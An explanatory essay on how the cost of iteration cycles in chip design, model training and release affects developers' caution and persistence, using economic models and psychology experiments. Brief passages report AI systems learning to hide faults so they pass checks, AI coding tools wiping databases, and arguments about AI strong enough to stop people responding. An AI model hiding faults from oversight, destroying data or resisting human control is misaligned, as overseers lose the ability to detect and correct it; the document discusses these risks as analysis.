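# How the cost of each iteration cycle shapes caution in AI development

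## What an iteration cycle costs, and how caution differs from commitment

People who make software, computer chips or AI models build a version, try it, learn from the result and revise. One such round is an iteration cycle, and its cost varies enormously between kinds of product. When a round is expensive, slow or impossible to undo, developers might test more before they commit. They might also become less willing to stop once they have committed. The same high cost could produce either effect or both.

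An editor who notices a wrong figure on a web page can publish a correction within minutes. Correcting a chip is much slower and more expensive. Factories print circuits onto silicon through masks, which work rather like stencils, and fixing a design fault usually means remaking some of them. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, Intel probably started on the masks for its Ice Lake server processor in early 2018 and had packaged chips to test late that year. The design then needed many respins, or further rounds of manufacture to correct faults. Intel launched the product in April 2021, more than two years after it first powered on one of the chips.

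Some programmers describe planning more carefully when undos or computer time were limited. In *When you can't press undo again*, Kucharski recalls writing code for his doctorate in a version of Mathematica that could undo only the last edit, so he began to plan several moves ahead, as in chess. He also repeats the writer Michael Lewis's account of a Russian programmer on Wall Street who had learned to program when computer time came in slots of minutes, and who therefore thought a program through before writing it down. When computer time is plentiful, the programmer said, people type an idea and erase it ten times. These are recollections, and the Russians who reached Wall Street were not a random sample. The stories also stop once the programmer commits to a plan, so they don't show what a careful planner does on finding, weeks later, that the plan was wrong.

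### Money, delay and irreversibility

Cycle cost has three parts: money, delay and irreversibility. The money goes to masks, computing time and staff. Delay is the calendar time before the developer has a result to learn from. Irreversibility is harm or loss that cannot be repaired later.

Delay slows learning as well as losing sales. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide to training language models from Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open ones, says iteration speed is what consistently sets successful teams apart. It argues that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. This judgment comes from experience, not a measured comparison, but it identifies a real drawback of caution, since each extra month of checking postpones what the team would learn from its next full attempt.

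A cycle is irreversible if the developer can't put things back as they were. Spending money that can't be recovered, which economists call a sunk cost, doesn't by itself make a cycle irreversible, since every cycle has some sunk costs.

A training run is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A large one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But engineers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, so if something breaks they can resume from the last good copy and lose only the work done since. Sometimes they lose more, as when Hugging Face restarted the training of its SmolLM3 model after a trillion tokens of text, but even then they can try again.

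Publishing the weights of a finished model is the opposite case. Uploading the files costs almost nothing and takes little time, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that nobody can roll back all the existing copies once the weights are available for download. Hosting sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can keep a copy or find one elsewhere. The developer also can't make anyone install a corrected version. AI coding tools are a smaller example. They have made each round of programming quick and cheap, but some have wiped out entire databases, as Kucharski notes.

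Different people also bear different parts of the cost. The developer pays for the computing time and bears the delay, but much of the harm from a dangerous model that can't be recalled would fall on strangers. A company might therefore weigh its own costs consistently and still be much less careful about a release than about wasting a training run. For example, the playbook's rule is that a team should never change anything without testing that it helps. Under this rule, a change is safe to adopt if it improves the model, or brings another benefit such as speed, without hurting performance too much. This guards against a model that performs badly, but not necessarily against one that causes harm.

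### Where AI developers commit themselves

A commitment point is the moment after which going back costs far more. In AI development, the three that matter most here are sending a chip design to the factory, starting the main training run, and releasing the model to the public.

Chip designers call the handover to the factory tape-out. After that, a correction requires new masks, new wafers and another wait, rather than just an edit to a design file and another run of the checks. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, reported a nine-month development cycle for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, and called it ultra-fast. According to Roach (2026), in *This is how AI should be used*, OpenAI had cut typical timelines in half, which would put the ordinary figure at around a year and a half. A respin, or corrected version of the chip, would not repeat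 the whole cycle, since most of the design survives.

The financial cost is harder to estimate. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* cites a projection of about $725 million to develop a single chip on the 2-nanometre manufacturing process, but says this probably covers a whole platform of several chips. Either way, the figure is a development budget, and only part of it is at risk at tape-out.

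The main training run comes after months of smaller experiments. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million. It calculated the cost in two ways, from the rental price of the chips and from the cost of owning and powering them. Both calculations use the same estimate of chip-hours, which rests on vague public statements by xAI and on assumptions about how far it had scaled up from Grok 3, so their agreement is limited support for the figure. The estimate is still a fair guide to the order of magnitude. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive known run cost roughly ten times what GPT-4's did in 2023, and that the top runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

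Runs have become longer as well as more expensive. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018 to longer training times. A developer who discovers at the end of a run that the training recipe was poor has lost that time too. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, gave this as the reason for experimenting first. He wants to be sure the algorithm is right before placing the large bet on computing.

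Spending half a billion dollars is a bigger risk for some developers than for others. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A run at Grok 4's estimated price would take about a twentieth of that, while a smaller developer could not afford one. If cost affects caution, the effect probably depends on the cost relative to what the developer can afford to lose, which the published price of a run measures poorly.

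How much a developer commits by releasing a model publicly depends on the form of release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which describes a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The programmer Willison (2026) had a script calling Fable 5 about once a minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm, so the withdrawal took less than five hours.

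Restoring access took longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 1 July as the date access returned, after the company had trained a new filter against the bypass technique that prompted the order. Even a hosted release therefore partly commits a company, because withdrawing the model interrupts customers who have built on it and can't undo what users have already done with it. But the company can still stop further use and correct faults for everyone at once, neither of which is possible after it publishes the weights.

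### Caution before, persistence after

Two hypotheses follow, and a single project can bear out both.

The caution hypothesis is that when cycles cost more, developers test more, rehearse more on cheap stand-ins, and wait longer before the commitment point. A check that costs ten thousand dollars makes no sense if a failed attempt costs a thousand, but it may be worthwhile if a failed attempt costs a hundred million. By the same reasoning, developers should test less when cycles become cheaper.

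The commitment hypothesis predicts that developers with costly cycles will then more often tolerate known faults and continue projects they would have dropped if another attempt had been cheap. Two mechanisms could produce this behavior, and they deserve very different judgments.

Suppose a chip comes back from the factory with a fault that software can work around at a small loss of speed, and revising and remanufacturing the chip would take another six months. Shipping the flawed chip may be the right decision. The designers are comparing future costs and benefits, and would decide the same way if they had been given the chip for free. Now suppose they ship a chip they would have scrapped if it had been free, because they can't bear to write off what they spent on it. This is escalation of commitment, which means continuing a failing course because of what has already gone into it. In both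 cases an outsider sees a company selling a chip with a known fault, and can tell the cases apart only by knowing how much time and money the company would have lost from that day on by stopping or repairing the chip.

At each commitment point the hypotheses predict different things:

| Commitment point | If costly cycles bring caution beforehand | If costly cycles bring persistence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
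| Tape-out | Designers spend more time simulating the chip | The company sells chips with known faults to avoid a respin |
| Main training run | Engineers run more small experiments and trial runs | The team continues a run after finding a fault in it |
| Public release | The developer tests for longer or starts with a small group | The developer leaves a model available after learning of a serious flaw |

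A team can easily show both patterns. It may spend a year checking a design because a respin is so expensive, then accept a fault in the finished chip for the same reason. Heavy testing might even make the team more likely to persist, since it adds to what the team has invested and to its confidence in the result. The number of tests a team runs before tape-out is therefore not enough to predict whether it would stop when it should.

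For either hypothesis, what developers do is better evidence than what they say, and it matters a great deal when they do it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results) while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. This delay counts as caution because the run had not begun, whereas stopping the run halfway would have been evidence about persistence. The most useful cases for the commitment hypothesis are those in which a developer examined a fault closely and decided to carry on, but companies have the least reason to publish them.

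### Why cost is hard to isolate

The main obstacle is confounding, because costly projects differ from cheap ones in other ways that also affect how carefully people work. They tend to be bigger and harder. Regulators watch them more closely, and rivals may be racing to finish first.

Spending on AI research shows how this complicates a comparison. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of three companies' spending on research computing went to the final training runs of released models. At OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, the share was about 10%. At the much smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, it was about 12% and 23%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models, and tests of ideas before a final run.

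The company with the largest budget devoted the smallest share to final runs, which is consistent with the caution hypothesis, but Denain and Wu suggest another reason why shares might differ. A company at the frontier has to find out for itself what works, while a follower can copy and skip many of the experiments. That could produce the same pattern regardless of what a failed run costs. They regard this explanation as unproven because the data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error. MiniMax's higher share, for example, depends heavily on a video model whose training cost they could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Much of the spending outside final runs also goes towards searching for better models, which a company would want to do even if failed runs were cheap.

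Regulation causes a different problem. Anthropic disputed the reason for the government order on Fable 5 and withdrew the model to comply with it. In a bare list of withdrawn models, this would look like a developer taking care after release. Government action can also change the cost of a release. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst quoted in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), thought OpenAI might now hesitate to ship its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. If he was right, regulation would produce caution partly by making a failed release more expensive, so a researcher who subtracted the effect of regulation would also remove some of the effect of cost.

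Competitors with broadly similar products can also behave differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause. Both companies were limiting or slowing some releases, but neither was stopping. Both train very expensive models, so expense alone does not explain the difference. OpenAI had just had a security incident, and the companies disagreed about how well their safeguards worked.

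The cleanest comparison would change the cost of each iteration while keeping the product and its makers the same. Psychologists can do this in experiments, though the stakes are far lower than in a training run. It occasionally happens by accident in industry, when a new method makes each attempt cheaper for people already doing the work. Nobody can assign one AI company cheap training runs and another expensive ones, so much of the study of frontier development depends on reconstructing individual decisions: what the developer knew, what it would have lost by stopping at that moment, and whether the commitment point had already passed.

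## What theory predicts about testing, stopping and releasing

Economists have worked on irreversible decisions since at least the 1970s. Their models describe a developer who weighs costs correctly and specify when that developer should test, restart or release. If real developers match this baseline, their behavior isn't evidence that they are reckless or stubborn.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

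Suppose a company has a product ready to release. The product works with probability 0.9, in which case the company gains 10, and has a serious fault with probability 0.1, in which case the company loses 50. Releasing at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so a company that had to release now or never should release.

Now suppose the company can buy a perfect test for 1. It releases the product only if it passes, so it gains 10 nine times in ten and otherwise loses nothing. After paying for the test, its expected gain is 8, twice as much as before, even though the product is the same.

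Economists call the source of this gain option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, in a paper about whether to develop or preserve a tract of land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out their model in its simplest form. There are two periods, and development in the first can't be undone in the second. Nobody knows the later benefits of developing or preserving at the outset, but everyone learns them at the start of the second period. One planner ignores the coming news, averages the possible benefits and chooses now. Another keeps the land as it is and chooses once the news is in. Option value is the difference between what the second planner and the first can expect from leaving the land alone at the start:

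option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

E stands for the average over possible outcomes. The difference is never negative, because a choice made with the information can't do worse on average than one made without it. In the release example, the first term is 9 and the second is 4, so the option value is 5 and the company should buy the test at any price below that. Fisher concedes that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including him, just used the averages.

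A company that should otherwise test first may do better to skip the test if it can roll back the release, which means withdrawing it and restoring the previous version. If a rollback limits the loss from a fault to 5, releasing untested is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, while testing first is still worth 8. As long as an untested release is better than none, a perfect test is worth running only when it costs less than the chance of a fault times the loss the fault would cause. With these numbers, the test is no longer worth running once rollback brings the loss below 10.

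Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book, and Fisher shows that their option value and the environmental one are formally equivalent. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. A firm that followed the textbook rule of investing whenever expected returns exceed the cost would build too soon.

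Pindyck then varies the price of the factory. The firm should wait if the price is above $642 and build at once if it is lower, because the first year's revenue is then worth more than the protection gained by waiting. The uncertainty about widgets stays the same, so only the factory's price changes the decision, which makes this a simple example of the caution hypothesis.

But expense matters here only because the firm can't get its money back. If it could sell the factory after a year for the full $800, building at once would be worth about $414, more than waiting, because the firm would collect the first year's revenue and could still sell if the price fell. Waiting also loses its value when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm, or when a patent is about to expire. In these cases the firm is just as uncertain but has no time to use what it would learn.

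Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend the original theory against a critic and repeat Arrow and Fisher's caution that an action nobody can undo may still be worth taking. Its irreversibility is one more drawback to weigh against the benefits.

### How many tests to run

Developers must choose among many imperfect tests, some crude and some realistic. Thomke and Bell (2001), in *Sequential Testing in Product Development*, model how often a company should test a design as the cost of changing it rises. In a simple form of their model, the best number of tests is the square root of the ratio of the avoidable cost to the cost of one test. They liken this result to the standard formula for how often a business should reorder stock.

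A simple calculation gives the same answer. Suppose a project would waste an amount A on late redesign if it ran a single test, and that n evenly spaced tests cut the waste to A/n because faults are found sooner. If each test costs t, the total cost is nt + A/n, which is lowest when the two terms are equal, at n = √(A/t). If A is $1 million and each test costs $10,000, the company should run ten tests.

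If both costs rise a hundredfold, to $100 million and $1 million, their ratio stays the same and the best number of tests is still ten. But spending on testing grows from $100,000 to $10 million, so anyone who judged caution by budgets would think the company had become far more careful.

The number of tests rises only if tests stay cheap while mistakes become more expensive. With $100 million at stake and tests still at $10,000, the company should run a hundred. Even then, its spending on tests grows more slowly than the stakes, falling from a tenth of the avoidable cost to a hundredth. If only a full-scale attempt would reveal the fault, a test costs about as much as the mistake, and the formula gives one test, which is the attempt itself.

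Costly cycles justify more testing only where a cheap stand-in for the real thing exists. A chip designer can simulate a circuit, and an engineer planning a large training run can try the recipe on a small model first. A cheap stand-in is much harder to find for hundreds of millions of people using a product in ways nobody planned.

The best choice of tests also depends on how they relate to one another. Thomke and Bell find that a manager should run a few realistic tests if each one refines the one before, but that a larger number of cheap, crude tests may be better if they find different problems. A series of ever larger practice runs before a training run looks like the first case, since the larger run should show most of what the smaller one did. A few big rehearsals could therefore be good preparation. Checks before a release look more like the second case, because a test of whether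 a model will help with hacking reveals little about whether it gives bad medical advice. Good preparation for a release might therefore be a long list of separate checks.

When delay is the expensive part of the cycle, developers can finish sooner by running tests in parallel. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke study this approach in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (2001). Developers can't use the results of one parallel test to plan another, so they need to run more tests. A company in a hurry may therefore run more tests than one that can wait.

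### When to restart a faulty project

Some faults get past the tests, and the team finds them halfway through the work. The team can then carry on, start again or give up.

Let V be the value of the finished project without the fault and F its value with the fault. Let R be the cost of the work still to do, and L the cost of redoing whatever a restart would throw away, including the delay. Carrying on is worth F − R, and restarting is worth V − R − L. The remaining work has to be done either way, so R cancels out, and the team should restart only if the gain in final value, V − F, is greater than L. Giving up is worth nothing, so carrying on is worse than giving up if F is less than R.

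This rule does not include past spending, but L is often close to the amount spent, because a restart discards the work that money bought. A team that bases its decision on past spending may therefore decide correctly even though its reasoning is flawed.

Suppose an attempt costs 100 in total and has a fault that would lower its final value by 40. If the team discovers the fault a tenth of the way through, restarting adds 10 to the cost and recovers 40, so the team should restart. If it discovers the fault nine tenths of the way through, restarting would cost an extra 90 to recover the same 40, so it should continue despite the fault. A team that continues after finding a fault late is therefore not necessarily committing the sunk cost fallacy.

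An attempt that costs only 10 gives a different pattern, even if the fault is just as harmful:

| | Attempt costs 10 | Attempt costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of restarting after early discovery | 1 | 10 |
| Cost of restarting after late discovery | 9 | 90 |
| Best response to late discovery | Restart | Carry on and lose 40 |
| Saving from finding the fault early | 8 | 30 |

If one project in five has such a fault, an early check that is sure to find it is worth up to 1.6 on the cheap project and up to 6 on the expensive one. A check that costs 3 therefore makes sense only on the expensive project. When attempts are expensive, even a developer who makes no reasoning errors will test more beforehand and restart less afterwards, so the caution and commitment hypotheses both hold without any psychological explanation.

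Escalation of commitment is different because the decision depends on what the team has already spent, even when redoing the work would cost a different amount. The two amounts usually rise and fall together, so escalation is easiest to identify when they differ. Suppose the price of computing falls during the project, and work that cost 90 would now cost 30 to repeat. Restarting would recover 40, so it is now worthwhile. A team that refuses because it can't bear to waste the original 90 is escalating. A checkpoint from just before the fault appeared creates a similar case, because it makes restarting cheap however much the team has already spent. Psychologists have measured this effect of past spending in experiments.

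Uncertainty can also justify continuing. Pindyck notes that models of irreversible investment help explain hysteresis, in which an effect outlasts its cause. In his example, a strong dollar encouraged foreign companies to sell in the United States, and they continued after it weakened. A company that leaves a market must pay to re-enter if conditions improve, so staying preserves the option to sell there later without that expense. On similar grounds, an engineer might let a doubtful training run continue for another week if the fault could be temporary and restarting would be expensive.

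The restart rule leads to the best decision for society only if the developer counts everyone's losses. Suppose the fault would cause losses of 40 to the developer and 60 to other people. Late in the project, a restart would cost 90 and prevent 100 in losses, so it would be worthwhile for society as a whole. But the developer counts only its own 40, so it carries on. This isn't the sunk cost fallacy, so training managers to ignore sunk costs wouldn't change the decision.

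### Releasing early and repairing later

A software company can also sell a product first and repair it afterwards. Arora, Caulkins and Telang model this choice in *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006). Writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand customers install it or ten million, so a large market makes repair cheap per customer. This gives a vendor with a large market reason to release early, with more bugs, and fix them later. Repairing physical goods brings no such saving, and in the model the size of the market has no effect on their quality. At comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a monopolist in physical goods but spends more on support after the sale.

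Developers who can patch therefore shift effort from before release to after it. A researcher who recorded only pre-release testing would see care decline and miss the later spending that replaced it.

Earlier release may even be good for customers, who get to use the product sooner. In the model, the software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, presumably because its high prices leave fewer customers to share the cost of each patch.

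Choudhary and Zhang extend the analysis to hosted software in *Patching the Cloud* (2015). In their model, a vendor that runs the software on its own computers does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller share of them than a vendor whose customers install the software themselves. This holds even though the hosting vendor bears more of the cost of defects.

Applied to AI, these models suggest that a company will test less before offering an AI model through its own service than before publishing the weights, which it can't recall. This prediction rests on two assumptions that fit ordinary software better than AI. The first is that defects harm customers, whose displeasure eventually reaches the vendor. But an AI model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers harms people who never bought it. The second is that repairs arrive in time to prevent most of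 the damage. In the release example, rollback made the test unnecessary because it cut the loss from 50 to 5. If most of the harm happened in the first hour and rollback cut the loss only to 45, releasing untested would be worth 4.5, and testing first would again be the better choice.

### Attackers, defenders and rival labs

A released AI model can help both sides of a conflict. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies this as a game with three players: a lab, a defender who maintains software, and an attacker who tries to exploit flaws in it. The lab has a new model that would make the attacker and defender faster, and it moves first by committing to when each gets access. The two then compete over 48 rounds, each representing a week.

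The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and then wait for users to install it. In the model, this wait is nine weeks, based on industry data. The attacker needs only to find the flaw and write a working exploit. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also build an exploit by comparing the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Each step has some chance of succeeding in a given week, and a better AI model raises that chance.

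The lab can release the model to both sides at once, withhold it from both, or give the defender a head start of a set number of weeks, during which the attacker has only the previous model. The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week it holds the model back from the public.

The main result is that the capability gap between attacker and defender matters far more than the level of capability they share. If both always have the newest model, the progress from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview makes attacks about a quarter more frequent but barely changes the defender's welfare. When releasing Mythos Preview, the lab's best policy is to give the defender a 24-week head start. This makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than under immediate public release and leaves the defender better off.

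The paper's success rates imply that, with Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to prepare an exploit and a defender needs about ten to ship a patch. An attacker who has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly twelve. Defenders who get Mythos Preview before attackers do can therefore, on average, ship the patch before the exploit is ready.

The same arithmetic weakens the paper's premise that the attacker always has the quicker route. If both sides used GPT-4o, the defender would ship after about 35 weeks and the attacker would need about 39. On these figures, the attacker's lead appeared only as the models improved.

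The figures are uncertain because they come from five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1, who estimated weekly success rates from benchmark results. Landolt and colleagues redrew the rates at random to reflect the panel's disagreement, and a head start remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws for each new model. Disagreement within the panel therefore usually doesn't change the result, but five personas of one model may share the same mistakes. There is also no public data on what delay costs a lab. The researchers chose a value within the range that gives the lab a real decision to make, and the best head start gets shorter as that value rises. The case for some head start is therefore stronger than the case for one of 24 weeks.

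The lab in this game also counts the defender's losses in full, which is unusually public-spirited. Landolt and colleagues accept that a real lab may choose a shorter window than would be best for society. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview to secure their software, which at least shows that a company will sometimes accept such a delay.

The game leaves out rival labs, which would probably shorten the window. A rival makes each week of delay more expensive, because customers can go elsewhere. It can also end the defender's advantage by releasing an equally capable model to everyone. An early version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, which Arora and colleagues circulated in 2003, includes a second firm. In that version, the firm whose product is worth more to customers releases earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, and invests more in patches. Competition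 may therefore reduce testing even at a company that judges the risks accurately, which is more worrying where no patch is possible.

### Whether AI allows trial and error

All of these models assume that a developer can learn about a fault before it is too late to act. People who work on AI disagree about whether that will stay true.

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, releasing gradually stronger models so that it and everyone else can learn from each one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also expect society to have time to adjust. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan argues that an AI agent has to learn many tasks inside real organisations, where collecting experience is slow and mistakes can do harm. He thinks this is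 why a tool that writes research reports, where a mistake does less harm than a bad purchase, has proved more useful than an agent that shops.

He also argues that if weak models spread, people can develop defences and strengthen them as the models improve, much as exposure to a disease builds immunity. If a safety measure prevents any exposure and then fails, society first encounters the problem in its most dangerous form.

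Option-value theory supports part of this. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that comes from separate research from information that comes only from going ahead, and they agree that the argument for some development is stronger in the second case. Their example is drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. The corresponding step for AI is a staged rollout, releasing to a small group first and widening only if nothing goes wrong. In the release example, suppose the company starts with 1% of its users and loses only 0.5 if the product is faulty. If the small release reliably reveals the fault and causes no delay, the plan is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 8.95, which is better than the perfect test.

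Fisher and Hanemann also ask whether going ahead is the only way to learn, and how far one needs to go. For environmental damage, they thought separate research was usually enough, since a biologist can study a plant's medicinal properties without clearing the forest. An AI developer can likewise study many dangers before release. A small rollout also works only if the fault shows up among the first users, the harm is proportional to their number, and the harm stops when the company withdraws the product.

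Critics of trial and error doubt that the most serious faults meet those conditions. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that people can probably fix problems they can see and work on repeatedly, so the greatest danger comes from cases where that process fails. Training against visible faults can make this worse, because a system that has learned to hide a fault passes the same checks as one that doesn't have it.

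Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people get many chances to learn from AI too weak to overpower humanity, but none from the first AI strong enough to do so. Methods developed on weak systems would therefore have to work the first time, under conditions in which nobody had been able to test them.

In the release example, the right decision depends heavily on the size of the loss. With a test that catches nine faults in ten and never rejects a good product, testing and then releasing is worth 7.5 when a fault causes a loss of 50. When the loss is 5,000, the same procedure is worth −42, and the company should not release at all. Release would be worthwhile only if the test caught more than 98% of faults. If developers can't learn how many faults their test misses without suffering one, they can't know whether it meets that threshold.

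Defenders of gradual release reply that holding back the intermediate models doesn't remove the dangerous step and may make it larger, because people then meet a much stronger system without experience of the ones before it. Narayanan adds that if no warning came, it would most likely be because people hadn't measured the right things. He believes progress will be continuous by default and that well-designed research can help keep it that way. He says that without some observable sign of danger, the case for costly precautions has the same structure as a case for preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow.

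Cotra answers that the first severe harms could come before the whole economy adopts AI. Regulation and wary customers slow legitimate uses, but they won't slow criminals in the same way. AI companies might also apply their systems mainly to their own research, so outsiders would feel the effects late and all at once. If much of what a system learns in simulations and inside the company carries over to the outside world, it could arrive with abilities that nobody had been prepared for by earlier products. Narayanan accepts that such a transfer would count against his view. It would also weaken the lesson developers were supposed to learn from public errors, since they would no longer need those errors to make the system capable.

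She then asks Narayanan what he would do if the first careful trial showed that AI could already talk high-school students through making smallpox. He would rather secure the supply of materials than pause AI development, and he hopes earlier tests would have given warning. But he could support some form of pause if the evidence were compelling and pausing would keep the ability from attackers, which it wouldn't if open models were just as good. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that stopping then is still too late, because their argument concerns systems that could prevent people from responding to the trial.

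Narayanan also says he could be persuaded that some level of capability is too dangerous to reach without new precautions, for example by evidence that better models shift the balance of cybersecurity towards attackers. He had not seen such a shift at the time of the conversation. The estimates in *The Oracle's Gambit* suggest one: from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of writing a working exploit rises from 0.14 to 0.26, while the chance of writing a patch rises only from 0.24 to 0.31. But these estimates come from a simulated panel, which is weak evidence for so large a question. Narayanan would prefer regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like the Cyber Grand Challenge that the US defence research agency DARPA ran until 2016.

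Narayanan and Cotra agree on one kind of measurement. Cotra proposes looking inside AI companies to see how far they already rely on their own systems, for instance whether AI is leading teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. Narayanan says that evidence of such reliance would substantially change his views.

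## Experiments and company data on planning and sunk costs

The economic models describe what a developer should do when attempts are expensive. Psychologists have studied how people behave in practice by making moves in a puzzle slower or harder to undo, without changing the puzzle itself.

### Planning when moves are costly

Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne ran some of the earliest of these experiments. One of their tasks was the eight-puzzle, in which the solver slides eight tiles around a three-by-three frame with one gap until they match a target arrangement. In experiments they published in 1998, some people could move a tile with a single key press and others had to type a string of characters. *Paying the price works* (Morgan and Patrick, 2013) reports that those who had to type paused longer between moves, showed more planning when they thought aloud, and solved the puzzle in fewer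 moves. Typing takes effort as well as time, so the result doesn't show which of the two made people plan.

In a follow-up, *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) used simpler costs. One experiment used the slide-jump puzzle, in which pieces change places by sliding into a space or jumping over a neighbour, and only the undo command was costly. Another used the eight-puzzle again, and the computer locked briefly after every move. In both experiments, people planned more and found shorter solutions when the cost was high. A third experiment used the lockout in a task resembling office administration and found the same effects.

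The undo experiment is the most relevant to commitment points because it made going back harder without making going forward harder. It is a controlled version of the situation Kucharski recalled, in which he planned several moves ahead when his software could undo only one edit.

Sometimes getting information takes more time or effort than making a change. In *The influence of goal-state access cost on planning during problem solving*, Waldron, Patrick and Duggan (2011) tested how this affects planning. In the first experiment, 36 participants rearranged coloured blocks on a screen to match a target pattern. One group could always see the pattern, another had to move the mouse over it to see it, and a third had to do the same and then wait 2.5 seconds. People who had to wait did more of their planning before they moved any blocks and less of it while moving them. The result was the same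 in a second experiment, which used a harder task similar to the eight-puzzle.

In both experiments, people who had to wait planned more but needed about as many moves as everyone else to solve the task. Morgan and Patrick suggest that the first task had so many easy routes that planning gave little advantage, and that people in the second may have used up their memory on the pattern.

They therefore tried the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which planning is known to help. The solver moves disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Each of their puzzles had four disks and took at least 15 moves. They assigned 36 students at random to the same three conditions:

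| | Target always visible | Mouse movement needed | Mouse movement and 2.5-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the target per puzzle | Not recorded | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Seconds before the first move, excluding the cost of looking | 7.7 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| Moves per puzzle | 22.7 | 21.7 | 18.2 |
| Puzzles solved in the minimum 15 moves | 13% | 22% | 50% |

Students who had to wait also got better with practice, while the others showed no clear improvement. The students who waited took no longer overall, even counting the waits. The delay had a surprisingly large effect on how people worked, considering that it added only about three seconds to each puzzle compared with moving the mouse alone.

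It is less clear why the wait led people to plan more. Morgan and Patrick assume that people planned in order to avoid the wait, but they acknowledge that it may have just given people time to think. If people plan in order to avoid waiting, they should plan more as the wait gets longer. If they plan because they have nothing else to do, a queue for computing time would increase planning only among engineers who didn't fill the time with other work.

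The students also looked at the target less than half as often when looking was slow. This fits Thomke and Bell's formula, in which a higher cost per test, with the stakes unchanged, means fewer tests. Someone who measured caution by counting checks would conclude that the delay made the students careless, although they planned more and made fewer mistakes.

It is uncertain whether people keep planning this way once the delay is gone. In a second experiment, Morgan and Patrick interrupted 54 students for ten seconds in the middle of half their puzzles. Students who had to wait to see the target remembered their plans better, resuming 6.3 of their nine interrupted puzzles without looking at it again, compared with 1.9 for those who only had to move the mouse. But some of the interruptions consisted of a smaller, three-disk Tower of Hanoi with no delay, and there the students used to waiting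 solved no more puzzles than the rest, so their better planning didn't visibly carry over to a new puzzle. Ten seconds is a short test, and a longer one might have given a different result.

### Programmers who had to wait for the computer

The nearest thing to an experiment on slow cycles in engineering dates from the 1960s. Most programmers then worked by batch, handing in a program and getting the results back hours later. Time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once from their own terminals, was replacing batch work. Its critics complained about the cost, and many also believed that constant access would make programmers lazy and careless.

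Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, tested this at the System Development Corporation, an American software company, with twelve programmers who had an average of seven years' experience. Each debugged two programs, one that solved algebraic equations typed in by a user and one that found a path through a maze. They debugged one program at a terminal. For the other, they gave written instructions to the staff and waited two hours for each result. Half the programmers used the terminal for the algebra program and half for the maze program.

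| | Terminal | Two-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to debug the algebra program | 34.5 | 50.2 |
| Hours to debug the maze program | 4.0 | 12.3 |
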